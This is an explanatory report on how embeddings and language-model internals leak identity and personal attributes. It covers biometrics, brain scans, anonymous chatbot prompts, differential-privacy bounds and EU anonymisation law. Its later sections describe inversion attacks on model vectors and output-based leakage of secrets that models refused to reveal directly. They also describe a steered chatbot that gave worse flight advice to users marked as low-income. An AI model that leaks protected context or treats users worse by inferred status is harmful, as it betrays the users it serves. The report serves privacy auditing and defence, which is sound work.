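The brain-scan study by Bajar and colleagues shows how much identity leakage and attribute leakage can differ. They tested five frozen encoders on MRI scans from two datasets that none of the encoders had been trained on. OASIS-2 has 150 people, with scans at least a year apart. MIRIAD has 69 people, with scans two weeks to two years apart.

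The linkage test matched each scan to the other scan with the most similar embedding. A match was correct if both scans came from the same person. The attribute inference test used a random forest, trained and tested on different people, to predict recorded sex.

| Encoder | OASIS-2: correct match | OASIS-2: sex | MIRIAD: correct match | MIRIAD: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1% | 67.7% | 99.7% | 69.5% |
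| DINO-ViT | 82.4% | 78.9% | 98.7% | 87.2% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5% | 70.1% | 97.9% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6% | 90.9% | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9% | 86.3% | 89.6% | 88.5% |
| Chance | 0.7% | 50% | 1.4% | 50% |

AnatCL reveals identity the most and sex the least of the five encoders on both datasets. SAM-Med3D reveals identity the least and sex the second most. A hospital that chose SAM-Med3D for its low matching rate would expose patients' sex more than it would with three of the other four encoders. Five encoders are too few to establish a general trade-off, but they show that a low identity score doesn't imply low attribute leakage.

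The results also show that identifying a person from embeddings is different from telling whether their scans were used in training. AnatCL's embeddings matched people almost perfectly on MIRIAD, although the model had not been trained on their scans from that dataset.

The differences between encoders probably reflect what each one preserves. AnatCL's training gives similar embeddings to people with similar anatomical measurements and ages, and Bajar and colleagues got nearly the same matching results from three of those anatomical measurements alone. SAM-Med3D was trained to outline organs. But the encoders also differ in architecture, training data and preprocessing, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training task.

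The attacker's data can change the ranking again. When Bajar and colleagues trained the sex classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to between 47.8% and 63.5% for four encoders. Brain-MRI-SSL, which had the highest accuracy within each dataset, scored 50.3% in one direction and 63.5% in the other, but SAM-Med3D scored 81.0% and 78.6%. SAM-Med3D, the safest encoder for identity, may therefore reveal the most about sex to an attacker whose labelled scans come from a different hospital.

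Matching depends on how many other scans of the person are available. When Bajar and colleagues limited MIRIAD to two to five scans per person, SAM-Med3D's matching rate fell from 89.6% to 62.5%. The rates for the other four encoders fell by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points.

### Suppressing gender in behavioural biometrics

Some encoders are meant to recognise people. In a system that checks a customer's voice or typing, high identification accuracy means the system works, and the privacy concern is whatever else the embedding reveals. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, tested 11 such models on nine datasets of voice, gaze, typing and gait. They trained four kinds of probe, including logistic regression, to predict gender, tested them on unseen users and reported the result from the strongest one.

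The models that recognised people best were not always the most revealing about gender. Of two voice models, ECAPA-TDNN was better at telling people apart, with an equal-error rate of 0.90% compared with 4.64% for WavLM. But probes predicted gender correctly for 94.8% of samples from WavLM and 86.1% from ECAPA-TDNN.

Khan and colleagues compare these accuracies with a chance level of 50%, which is too low when a dataset is unbalanced. In KeyRecs, a typing dataset, 60 of the 99 people with a recorded gender are men. If the test users have the same balance, always guessing "man" would be right about 61% of the time, not far below the 66.7% and 69.1% reported for the two typing models.

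They then tried four methods of hiding gender while preserving identity, and the table shows some results for two of them. One trains an encoder and decoder adversarially to rebuild the embedding without gender. The other, variable elimination, deletes the directions most associated with gender.

| Embedding | Method | Equal-error rate | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, ECAPA-TDNN | Adversarial | 0.90% → 0.97% | 86.1% → 52.1% |
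| Voice, WavLM | Adversarial | 4.64% → 4.84% | 94.8% → 57.0% |
| Typing with motion, BehaveFormer | Variable elimination | 12.24% → 44.71% | 63.5% → 55.4% |
| Typing with motion, BehaveFormer | Adversarial | 12.24% → 13.01% | 63.5% → 53.4% |
| Typing, Type2Branch | Adversarial | 8.07% → 11.58% | 62.7% → 65.2% |

In the voice embeddings, gender was easy to predict and easy to remove, with almost no loss of identity information. For BehaveFormer, variable elimination removed a much smaller gender signal but nearly destroyed the ability to recognise users (an equal-error rate of 50% is chance). The amount of gender leakage before treatment was therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to remove without harming recognition.

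Khan and colleagues conclude that typing embeddings resist all four methods because gender and identity are entangled in them. But in their results, the adversarial method worked well on BehaveFormer and failed on Type2Branch, so the outcome depends on the encoder and method as well as the type of signal. They also infer the entanglement from the suppression results and do not measure it separately.

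A suppression method can have the opposite of its intended effect. On a gaze dataset of 96 people, PASS raised gender accuracy for one model from 56.9% to 79.2%, while identification accuracy fell from 93.9% to 90.7%. With so few people, chance may explain part of the increase. An auditor who measured only identification would have recorded a small improvement in privacy.

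## What an accuracy figure says about the risk to one person

Even an audit that measures the right thing usually reports an average over everyone in the test. A wristband wearer can't learn from that average alone whether the insurer could identify them, because that also depends on how identifiable they are, how many candidates the insurer searches, and how many samples it has.

### One average, two different situations

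Suppose a probe scores 10% on 100 wearers, where chance is 1%. It might correctly identify ten of them from every sample and the other 90 from none, in which case any embedding from one of the ten reveals who that person is. Or it might correctly identify each of the 100 in one sample out of ten.

The risk also depends on whether the attacker can tell which guesses are right. If the probe assigns high probabilities to its guesses for the ten people it identifies correctly and low ones to the rest, the attacker can act only on the confident guesses and almost always be right. If everyone is equally hard to recognise, most guesses are wrong and the attacker may be unable to tell which are right. However, an attacker who makes 20 independent guesses about one wearer has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one right.

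An auditor can distinguish these situations by calculating accuracy separately for each person and reporting the whole distribution, including the results for the people the probe recognises most often. This takes many test samples per person. With only ten samples each, even if the probe's true accuracy were 10% for everyone, it would score 30% or more on about seven of the 100 wearers by chance.

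### Searching a larger group

Suppose the insurer compares a nameless embedding with those of 100,000 customers and accepts any pair that scores above a threshold. If one in 10,000 different-person pairs passes, the search would produce about ten false matches. Even if the true owner is a customer and the threshold accepts 94% of same-person pairs, as it did for ArcFace in the face audit, only about 9% of the matches would be correct. Among 50 customers, the same threshold would produce a false match in only about one in 200 searches.

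People in a large database are still at risk, because the insurer could narrow down the ten or so matches by age or city. A false match can also harm someone, because the insurer may attach a stranger's health data to that person's name. The average false-accept rate doesn't show who is most at risk of this, since people who resemble many others will turn up in more searches.

Accuracy at choosing from a closed list can also fall as the list grows. Muhaimin and Nagarajan trained a neural network to identify people from EEG recorded while they imagined moving a hand. On groups drawn from the same dataset, it scored 87.0% with nine people, 82.4% with 18, 74.0% with 27 and 66.1% with 54, although its accuracy rose from about 8 times chance to 36 times chance. Their strongest attacker, a support vector machine, did just as well on these 54 people as on a separate dataset of nine. The effect of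 a longer list therefore depends on the attacker, and results from 54 people are a poor basis for predicting accuracy among 100,000.

### Combining many samples

A weak guess can become a strong one if the attacker can repeat it. Suppose the insurer must decide which of two wearers produced a set of embeddings, and a guess from one embedding is right 60% of the time. With 25 independent guesses and a majority vote, the insurer is right whenever at least 13 guesses are right, which happens with a probability of

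Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ = 0.85, summed over k = 13 to 25

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k guesses are right. This matters most for data that reveal little in a single sample, such as the gaze tokens in Vimalkanth and Mitra's audit.

Voting usually improves accuracy less on real samples because their errors are not independent. If someone's gait resembles another wearer's, the probe will tend to make the same mistake in every sample. In the extreme case, the probe is always right for 60% of people and always wrong for the other 40%, and voting leaves the accuracy at 60%. With a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same person, 25 guesses are equivalent to roughly three independent ones, which would give an accuracy of about 65%.

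Muhaimin and Nagarajan measured this on their EEG data. They built a template for each person from one session, then tried to identify people from one or more trials of a later session. One method averaged the trials and picked the nearest template. Another classified each trial separately and took a majority vote.

| People | Method | 1 trial | 5 trials | 50 trials | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
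| 9 | Average | 88.3% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | Vote | 92.2% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 54 | Average | 82.5% | 87.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| 54 | Vote | 90.4% | 92.3% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

Single-trial accuracy was about 90% with 54 people. If errors had been independent, a vote over five trials would have been right more than 99% of the time, but it was right 92.3% of the time. A vote over all trials identified 51 people correctly and three incorrectly, an accuracy of 94.4%. Combining trials made identification nearly certain for most people and consistently wrong for a few.

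In the smaller dataset, voting slightly lowered average accuracy. It identified eight of the nine people (88.9%), but it discarded the occasional correct guesses about the ninth. Averaging worked better there because it cancels variation between trials but keeps each person's typical pattern.

The study also tested a defence that gives everyone's EEG patterns the same average and a similar spread. Afterwards, none of the pooling methods beat chance by more than two percentage points. But these methods were already near chance on single trials, with an accuracy of at most 2.6% among 54 people. A different attacker still identified 9.9% of single trials after the defence, and a neural network that read the signal directly identified 38.1%. The pooled test included neither, so it doesn't show that a stronger attacker would fail with a whole session.

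### When identification and verification disagree

Chandra (2026), in *Mixed-Precision Information Bottlenecks for On-Device Trait-State Disentanglement in Bipolar Agitation Detection*, describes a small model that detects agitation in the voices of people with bipolar disorder. It encodes speech as 32 four-bit numbers to leave little room for the speaker's identity. In a test with 120 speakers, the top guess of the speaker's identity was right 8.3% of the time, ten times the chance level of 0.83%. The correct speaker was in the top five guesses 28% of the time, compared with 4.2% by chance. Yet the equal-error rate for verification was 42%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

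Both results can hold if a few speakers are easy to recognise. Suppose the attacker always recognises nine of the 120 speakers and guesses blindly among the other 111. It names the right person 10/120 of the time, or 8.3%. In verification, same-speaker pairs from the nine always pass, but all other pairs get random scores. The equal-error rate is therefore about 48%, close to the 50% expected from chance, even though the nine speakers have almost no privacy.

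Verification also applies one threshold to all recordings, while identification compares only the scores for a single recording. Suppose a clear recording scores 0.9 against its true speaker and 0.8 against everyone else, and a noisy one scores 0.4 and 0.3. Identification is perfect, but no single threshold separates the same-speaker pairs from the others. Chandra used raw similarity scores without adjusting for such differences between recordings.

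The verification figure is also imprecise. It comes from only 120 same-speaker comparisons, so sampling error alone could move it by about nine points in either direction.

The embeddings probably reveal something about individual speakers as well as their age and gender, although Chandra suggests that the remaining accuracy of 8.3% comes only from age and gender. An attacker who knew each speaker's gender and which of the study's three age bands they belonged to could place them in one of six groups. Guessing at random within the right group would succeed at most 6/120 of the time, or 5%. Age and gender could explain 8.3% only if the embeddings revealed age more finely than these bands, which seems unlikely given a reported correlation with age of only 0.08.

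Ordinary accuracy can be even more misleading in verification. Muhaimin and Nagarajan ran a published method that decides whether an EEG sample comes from one person or from any of 53 others. On data protected by their defence, the method was right 98.16% of the time but rejected 98.9% of the target person's samples. Always answering "someone else" would have been right 98.1% of the time (53/54).

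### Re-identifying anonymous chatbot users

Some services let people use chatbots anonymously by removing names and network addresses before passing prompts to the chatbot's provider. The provider still sees the text and may have older conversations from the same people under their real names. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompt embeddings could link the anonymous prompts to those older conversations.

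The experiment used two public datasets, SWE-Chat, which contains programmers' conversations with coding assistants, and WildChat, which contains general chatbot conversations. It treated the newest quarter of each dataset as anonymous and the earlier conversations as having known authors. An attacker computed a 3,072-number embedding of each conversation and, in one method, looked for the known conversation most similar to the anonymous one. The attacker could also decide that the author was not among the known users.

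The detection and identification rate is the share of known users for whom the attacker correctly links at least one conversation. The false-accept rate is the share of unknown users for whom the attacker wrongly accepts at least one conversation. At a false-accept rate of 10%, the attacks linked 50–75% of about 30 known SWE-Chat users, compared with at most 5% for random guessing. On WildChat, they linked up to about 10% of the 500 to 1,500 known users in the test, compared with at most 1% for random guessing.

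Counting a person as identified after one correct link is a reasonable measure of harm, because one link can expose a sensitive conversation. It also gives the attacker more chances against heavy users. SWE-Chat users average 27 conversations and WildChat users seven, which may explain part of the gap between the datasets. SWE-Chat also has far fewer candidates, and programmers probably return to the same projects, so the attack may be detecting the project as much as the person. With only 30 people, a rate of 60% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

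A more accurate attack does not necessarily expose more people. On WildChat, logistic regression linked noticeably more conversations than the other methods but about the same number of users, presumably because many of the extra conversations came from users it had already linked.

The false-accept rate determines how far the provider could trust a match. Suppose 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown people use an anonymising service, and the attack performs as it did on WildChat. It would correctly link about 100 known users, give some other known users the wrong name, and wrongly accept about 100 unknown users as known. At most about half of the people it flagged would be correctly identified. That could be good enough for targeted advertising but would be poor evidence in a lawsuit.

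Rewriting the prompts to remove personal details or change the writing style barely reduced the number of people linked. A defence has to disguise all of a person's conversations, because an attacker needs to link only one of them.

### Bounds that cover every attacker

A measured attack gives only a lower bound on risk. An upper bound has to cover every possible attacker, which requires assumptions about how the data are generated and what else the attacker knows.

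#### The best possible guess

Carey, Dick and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Re-identification Risk*, define risk as the probability of naming a randomly chosen user from their representation, such as an embedding or a code. Suppose there are n equally likely users, and P(o | i) is the probability that user i produces representation o. The best guess for each o is the user most likely to produce it, so no attacker can be right more often than

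(1/n) Σₒ maxᵢ P(o | i)

An attacker who knows all these probabilities can reach this limit. But the limit is an average, so, like a probe's accuracy, it can hide differences in risk between people. For example, suppose ten of 100 wearers each have a unique code and the other 90 share one code. The limit is (10 + 1)/100, or 11%, but anyone who knows the codes can identify the ten every time.

Releasing everyone's data together can increase the risk. Suppose wearer A produces code 1 half the time and code 3 otherwise, while wearer B produces code 2 half the time and code 3 otherwise. The best attacker who sees one code is right 75% of the time. If the company releases one code from each wearer and the attacker knows this, the attacker can identify both wearers whenever code 1 or code 2 appears. At least one of those codes appears 75% of the time, and the attacker has a 50% chance of guessing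 correctly in the remaining cases, so accuracy rises to 87.5%.

The framework assumes a finite set of possible representations and no useful information beyond what the model includes. Carey and colleagues call this a closed world and acknowledge that it is sometimes unrealistic. In practice, someone has to know or model every user's probabilities. This may be possible for a short code, but long embeddings almost never repeat exactly, so counting each observed vector as a separate code would give an uninformative limit of 100%.

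Carey and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, applied the framework to the Topics API, an advertising system for Google's Chrome browser. Each week, the browser picks a user's top five interests from a list of about 350. A website that requests a topic usually receives one of the five at random, but 5% of the time it receives a random topic from the whole list. Two websites could compare the topics they receive over several weeks to find visitors they have in common.

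In a simulation with 10 million users, the attacks matched fewer than 3% of people after eight weekly periods, which overlapped because the data covered only four weeks. A rate of 3% would mean 300,000 people, while a random guess has a one in 10 million chance of matching a given person. The framework yields the best attack if topics are independent from week to week, but a neural network did slightly better than a simplified version of that attack, so the result is not an upper bound. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs* (2025) uses the same definition of risk to check whether synthetic browsing data reproduce the risk in real data.

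#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a release can depend on whose data went into it. In the local form, the company adds randomness to each person's data so that, for any two people, the probabilities of any output differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With δ = 0, Carey and colleagues prove that no attacker can identify a user chosen at random from n users with accuracy above e^ε/n.

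For 50 wearers and ε = 1, this limit is 5.4%, compared with a chance level of 2%. With ε = 4, the limit exceeds 100% for 50 wearers and is therefore useless, though it would still be tiny for 10 million.

Differential privacy also protects each individual, because it covers every pair of people. If the insurer thinks A and B are equally likely to have produced an embedding, seeing the embedding cannot raise the probability of either above 73% when ε = 1. A two-way guess that is right 60% of the time for both people requires an ε of at least ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. ε adds up over releases that each use fresh randomness, so the guarantee for 25 releases at 0.41 is only a total ε of about 10, which would allow odds of more than 20,000 to 1 on one person over the other.

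Zareian Jahromi, Bondalakunta and colleagues (2026), in *Picture the Epsilon*, apply the definition to a system that transforms photographs of faces. In their identity-indexed version, the protected input is a person's identity. The system draws a random photograph of that person, transforms it and releases one result, which an encoder turns into an embedding. For every ordered pair of people A and B, and every set S of possible embeddings, it must hold that

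Pr(S | A) ≤ e^ε Pr(S | B) + δ

The definition assumes a fixed list of people and covers one release based on a randomly drawn photograph. It does not directly cover someone who sends the same picture repeatedly, and several releases need a separate calculation.

The inequality also limits how well any classifier can distinguish A from B. If a classifier mistakes B for A with probability f and A for B with probability m, then f + e^ε m and m + e^ε f must both be at least 1 − δ. An auditor can therefore disprove a claimed ε by finding a classifier that makes fewer errors than these bounds allow. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues choose the classifier and its threshold on one part of the data, test it once on the rest, and allow for sampling error in both error rates.

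Failing to disprove a claim of privacy does not prove it. In the face experiments, a classifier that made no errors on 30 test samples per person could show only that ε was at least 1.277. With 15 samples the lower bound was 0.454, and with ten it was zero. An audit can also report leakage that does not exist. In simulations where the true ε was zero, one formula that converts distances between embeddings into an "epsilon" gave a typical value of 28.6 with 30 samples per person.

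#### What the guarantee costs

Differential privacy usually requires adding noise, which can destroy the information the company wants to share. Muhaimin and Nagarajan added standard differential-privacy noise to their EEG measurements from nine people. Accuracy at identifying which of four movements someone was imagining fell to between 29% and 36%, where chance is 25%. Their own defence, which doesn't guarantee differential privacy, kept it at 64.9%. Even with the noise, their strongest attacker for this kind of data identified people 21.7% to 34.2% of the time, two to three times chance.

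Pham and colleagues tried a differentially private method that replaces words in prompts at random. They set ε to 100 per word, which is so large that the privacy guarantee is practically meaningless. The rewritten conversations were unintelligible, but the attacker could still link 40% to 50% of the known SWE-Chat users to at least one of them at a 10% false-accept rate.

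## Encoded in the model, used by the model and exposed to an outsider

The attackers in most of these audits already have the embeddings, but a real outsider may have no way to get them. The word "leakage" runs together three separate facts:

- Identity is encoded if a probe can predict it from the embedding.
- Identity is used if the system's output depends on it.
- Identity is exposed if someone outside the company can obtain it.

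Each can be true without the other two.

| Wristband case | Encoded | Used | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The embedding reveals the wearer's gait, but the activity classifier ignores it and the vectors stay on the band | Yes | No | No |
| The embedding reveals nothing about the wearer, but the app looks up the account and applies a walking threshold tuned to that person | No | Yes | No |
| The band broadcasts its serial number, which a neighbour's phone can record | No | No | Yes |

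An identity probe tests only whether identity is encoded.

### Information that a model encodes but does not use

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first depends on the activity, and the second is +1 for wearer A and −1 for wearer B. A probe can identify the wearer every time from the second coordinate.

Suppose the activity classifier doubles the first coordinate and predicts walking if the result is above zero. It ignores the second coordinate, so identity has no effect on its output. A second classifier might do the same but also add half the second coordinate. If the first coordinate is −0.2 for both A and B, A's score is −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 and B's is −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9, so it predicts that A is walking and B is sitting. The identity probe is equally accurate with either classifier, because the embeddings are the same.

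*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested whether real models encode properties they don't need. The researchers trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In some of the training data, a property such as verb tense could not help with the task. Probes predicted the property about equally well whether or not the models had needed it. This held even when the models learned their word vectors from scratch, so pretrained vectors could not explain it. In artificial tasks where the researchers varied how a property related to the correct answer, models encoded the property well above chance even when it was random noise.

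Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's internal vectors and checking whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), removing properties such as part of speech and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much removing that property hurt BERT's word predictions.

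The wristband company could erase identity from its embeddings and pass them to the existing activity classifier without retraining it. It should also try deleting the same number of random directions, because any deletion can lower accuracy. The result could still mislead in two ways:

- If the eraser is linear, a nonlinear activity classifier may go on using the identity information that remains.
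- If one wearer only ever sits, erasing identity also erases information about sitting. Accuracy could then fall even if the classifier made no distinction between wearers.

### Reading a user's attributes and then changing them

Chen and colleagues tested reading and influence separately in their chatbot dashboard. After training the probes that predict a user's attributes, they altered the chatbot's internal vectors while it was answering:

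x′ = x + Nv

Here x is the original vector, v is the direction of a probe's weights, and N sets the size of the change. The change was applied to ten of the model's layers and repeated until the answer was complete.

For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, once with its vectors pushed towards one value, such as high socioeconomic status, and once with them pushed towards the opposite. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to its value, which it would get right half the time by guessing. The table gives the share of questions it matched correctly for each of two sets of probes.

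| Attribute | Probes trained on an added sentence about the user | Probes trained on the user's own message |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 93% | 97% |

The probes trained on the added sentence were slightly better at predicting all four attributes but worse at changing the answers, succeeding on 105 of the 120 questions compared with 117 for the other set. Higher accuracy therefore did not mean more influence, even between probes for the same attribute in the same model.

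Some of the changes were subtle. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

These experiments show that the probe's direction can influence the answer, but not how much the chatbot normally relies on it. Chen and colleagues chose the layers and the strength of the push by trying them on a few other questions, and a large enough push may produce vectors that never occur in ordinary use. Removing the attribute, as in amnesic probing, would test normal reliance more directly.

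The Hawaii answer could harm a user without any privacy breach, since someone on a low income could get worse travel advice even if nobody else learned their income. An outsider with access to the internal vectors could also predict the user's income even if it had no effect on the answers.

### Who can obtain embeddings

Whether identity is exposed depends on who receives which vectors.

| Party | What it can see |
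|---|---|
| The operator of a vector database, which stores embeddings and searches for similar ones, or anyone who breaks into it | Usually final-layer embeddings |
| A server that runs some of the model's layers for a phone or another server | Internal vectors from the layer where the work is divided |
| An outside safety auditor | Internal vectors from whichever layers the auditor monitors |
| A business partner, such as the insurer | Whatever the company sends |
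| The provider that runs the whole model | The input, all the internal vectors and the output |

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes the second and third cases for language models. Splitting a model between machines lets a user keep the raw text on their own device, and auditors can use internal vectors to detect factual errors or attempts to bypass safety rules. A probe on the final layer doesn't measure what the auditors or the operators of the other machines could learn.

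The provider, by contrast, usually has the input itself. In the experiments on anonymised prompts, for example, the provider computed embeddings from text it could already read, so hiding the embeddings from it would not protect anyone.

### Attacks that need no enrolment data

An identity probe needs enrolment data, but several attacks from 2025 and 2026 show that embeddings can be unsafe even with a recipient who has none.

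Dong and colleagues recovered the input text itself from a model's internal vectors. An attacker with the model's weights can search for a text that would produce the observed vectors. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, this search recovered a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens with a score of 86.9 out of 100. The score combines the share of recovered tokens that were correct with the share of original tokens that were recovered. A second attack, for someone who cannot see the weights but can run their own texts through the model, scored 81.6 on texts of about 1,000 tokens. None of the four defences they tested, which included rounding the numbers and adding noise, stopped this second attack without badly damaging the model's answers.

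If the consultation contains the patient's name, the attacker can simply read it, even if nobody has enrolled the patient.

Llama-3-8B produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so the attacker had about 17 million numbers to work with. The wristband's embedding has only a few hundred, so the result does not show that an attacker could rebuild half a minute of movement from one such embedding.

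In *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) inferred personal attributes from the vectors that machines exchange when they run a language model together. Without any labelled pairs of vectors and attributes, their attacker compared the intercepted vectors with a list of candidate attributes and chose the closest match. The best accuracies on three datasets were between 98.0% and 99.7%. Because the method compares short stretches of the input, it probably works best when the text mentions the attribute explicitly.

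#### Searching and naming stored faces

Face-recognition systems store an embedding of each enrolled person, called a template, to compare with new photographs. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* shows that anyone who can pair a system's templates with a public model's embeddings can make them searchable with one linear fit. The researchers ran the same photographs through a face-recognition model and a public image-and-text model such as CLIP, then found the matrix W that minimises

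Σᵢ ‖(aᵢ − μₐ)W − (cᵢ − μ_c)‖²

where aᵢ is the face-recognition embedding of photograph i, cᵢ is the public model's embedding of it, and μₐ and μ_c are the two averages. The photographs don't need names or any other labels, and the fit takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor.

Multiplying a stored template by W, with the averages adjusted, places it among the public model's embeddings, where it can be compared with text. The researchers searched one collection using descriptions such as "an old person". On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best converted templates scored 0.765, almost the same as CLIP's own embeddings of the photographs (0.767). A random matrix scored 0.289. An image generator could also produce a plausible likeness from a converted template, usually with the right broad features but not accurate enough for face recognition.

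Given a list of 500 celebrities, the attack chose the right name for 63.0% of photographs with the best face-recognition model and 16.7% with ArcFace, compared with 0.2% by chance. The attacker had no labelled photographs of these people. CLIP, a public model, in effect served as the enrolment data because it had learned to associate famous faces with names during training.

Naming works much better for famous people. In a test on another dataset, accuracy was 95.2% for people with more than 50 photographs in the dataset, a rough measure of fame, and 11.6% for people with only one. The attack also performed poorly when it had to reject strangers. With the threshold set to let through 1% of them, it accepted and correctly named only 25.9% of the photographs of listed people, even with the best model.

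The matrix only converts what the template already contains into a form that public tools can use. As the researchers point out, it adds no information about a person.

#### What the wristband audit should add

Given these results, the auditor has reason to check whether the insurer can run the encoder on its own data and whether there is a public model trained on similar data, as well as which named recordings the insurer holds. A public model that links wrist movements to names seems unlikely, so the naming attack on faces probably has no close equivalent here. But a public model trained to predict health from movement might let the insurer infer illnesses. The auditor could test this by running the company's own recordings through both encoders, fitting a linear map between the two sets of embeddings and applying the public model's predictor. Tai's decoders for brain signals transferred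 between encoders in much the same way.

### Leaks through the model's text

A model can also reveal private information to someone who sees only its output. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial language models a number to keep secret, then asked them for unrelated text. All eight refused direct requests for the number. The researchers then trained a separate decoder on each model's outputs to predict the number from the unrelated text.

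The decoder recovered every two-digit number from two of the models and 82% of four-digit numbers from one. On two other models, it did no better than chance for numbers with four or more digits. Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression, in which a model systematically avoids writing the value it has to protect, so the value's absence becomes noticeable over many answers.

The attacker had to know how long the number was, and the model's instructions had to specify what to protect. Inferring ordinary facts, such as health conditions and financial events, from a user's stored memories was much harder. The decoder detected 63.8% of the true facts but wrongly reported about 32% of the false ones. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, it detected only 14.0% of the true facts.

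The secret in these experiments affected what the model wrote, and the attacker could see that writing. Nobody saw an internal vector, so an identity probe on the embeddings would not have measured the leak. Anyone who read the Hawaii answer might similarly get a clue to the user's income. If the wristband company sends the insurer only activity labels, the auditor should train the probe on those labels, just as Vimalkanth and Mitra tested gaze outputs as well as embeddings.

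### Identifiability in European law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the answer also depends on who has the data. The GDPR applies to personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, given factors including cost, time, available technology and any additional information the recipient could obtain.

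The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies this test to AI models trained on personal data. It concerns the people in the training data, so it doesn't directly settle the status of embeddings computed from new users' data. Two of its points are still useful for an embedding audit: a model open to the public may need tougher testing than one available only to employees, and passing tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Likewise, a low probe score is only evidence of resistance to that probe.

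In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in EDPS v SRB on whose ability to identify people matters. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without information that would directly identify who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

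According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and it depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them at that point. The board therefore had to tell people about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them.

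The judgment interprets the data-protection rules for EU institutions. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, apply its reasoning to the GDPR. Several points in the draft would affect the wristband company:

- Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The insurer wouldn't need a name.
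- A partner that lacks the skill to identify wearers still has the means if it could easily hire someone to do it.
- If a partner is likely to pass the embeddings to someone who may be able to identify wearers, the embeddings count as personal data for the partner too.
- If a partner only processes embeddings on the company's behalf, the company's ability to identify wearers decides the matter for both.
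- A contract that forbids identification can support technical protection but does not count as a legal prohibition. The contracts that He and colleagues recommend would therefore not make embeddings anonymous by themselves.

The legal definition has also been politically disputed. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes how the European Commission wrote its own interpretation of the judgment into a proposed reform called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the European Union, which represents member states, rejected that approach in February 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the Council agreed in October to keep the existing definition as it entered negotiations on the final law.

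### What a probe score contributes to the legal test

A high probe score shows that identification is technically possible for someone with similar enrolment data. It doesn't show whether a particular recipient has that data or could reasonably get it. The same limit would apply if the wristband probe scored 60% on recordings from a new session.

| Who has the embeddings | Other information it has | What the 60% shows |
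|---|---|---|
| The wristband company | Customer accounts linked to the vectors | Very little, because the company can already look up the wearer |
| The insurer | Weeks of named recordings from policyholders | Strong evidence that it can identify many of those policyholders |
| A university research group | No named recordings | That it could identify wearers if it obtained named recordings |

For the research group, the auditor would have to find out whether named recordings are available elsewhere, whether the group might pass the embeddings on, and whether an attack without enrolment data would work. If the embeddings are personal data, the company may still be allowed to share them, but it has to comply with the GDPR.

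An average score also doesn't show the risk to each person. Under the draft guidelines, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, and an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. However, the attacker must be confident enough in the result to act on it. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell which of the inferences is correct, so the draft does not treat the attack as effective.

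A probe that averages 10% accuracy on 100 wearers could therefore support either legal conclusion. An attack that confidently and correctly identifies the same ten people every time is effective against those ten, but one that is right about each wearer one time in ten, with no indication of which guesses are right, may not be effective. A lawyer would need to know the probe's accuracy for each person and how often its most confident guesses are right.

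The assessment can also go out of date. The EDPB warns that a data leak can give a recipient information it did not have before, and recommends leaving a safety margin and reassessing from time to time. If someone published named recordings from the wristband, the research group could train the same probe as the insurer, and embeddings that had been anonymous for the group might become personal data.
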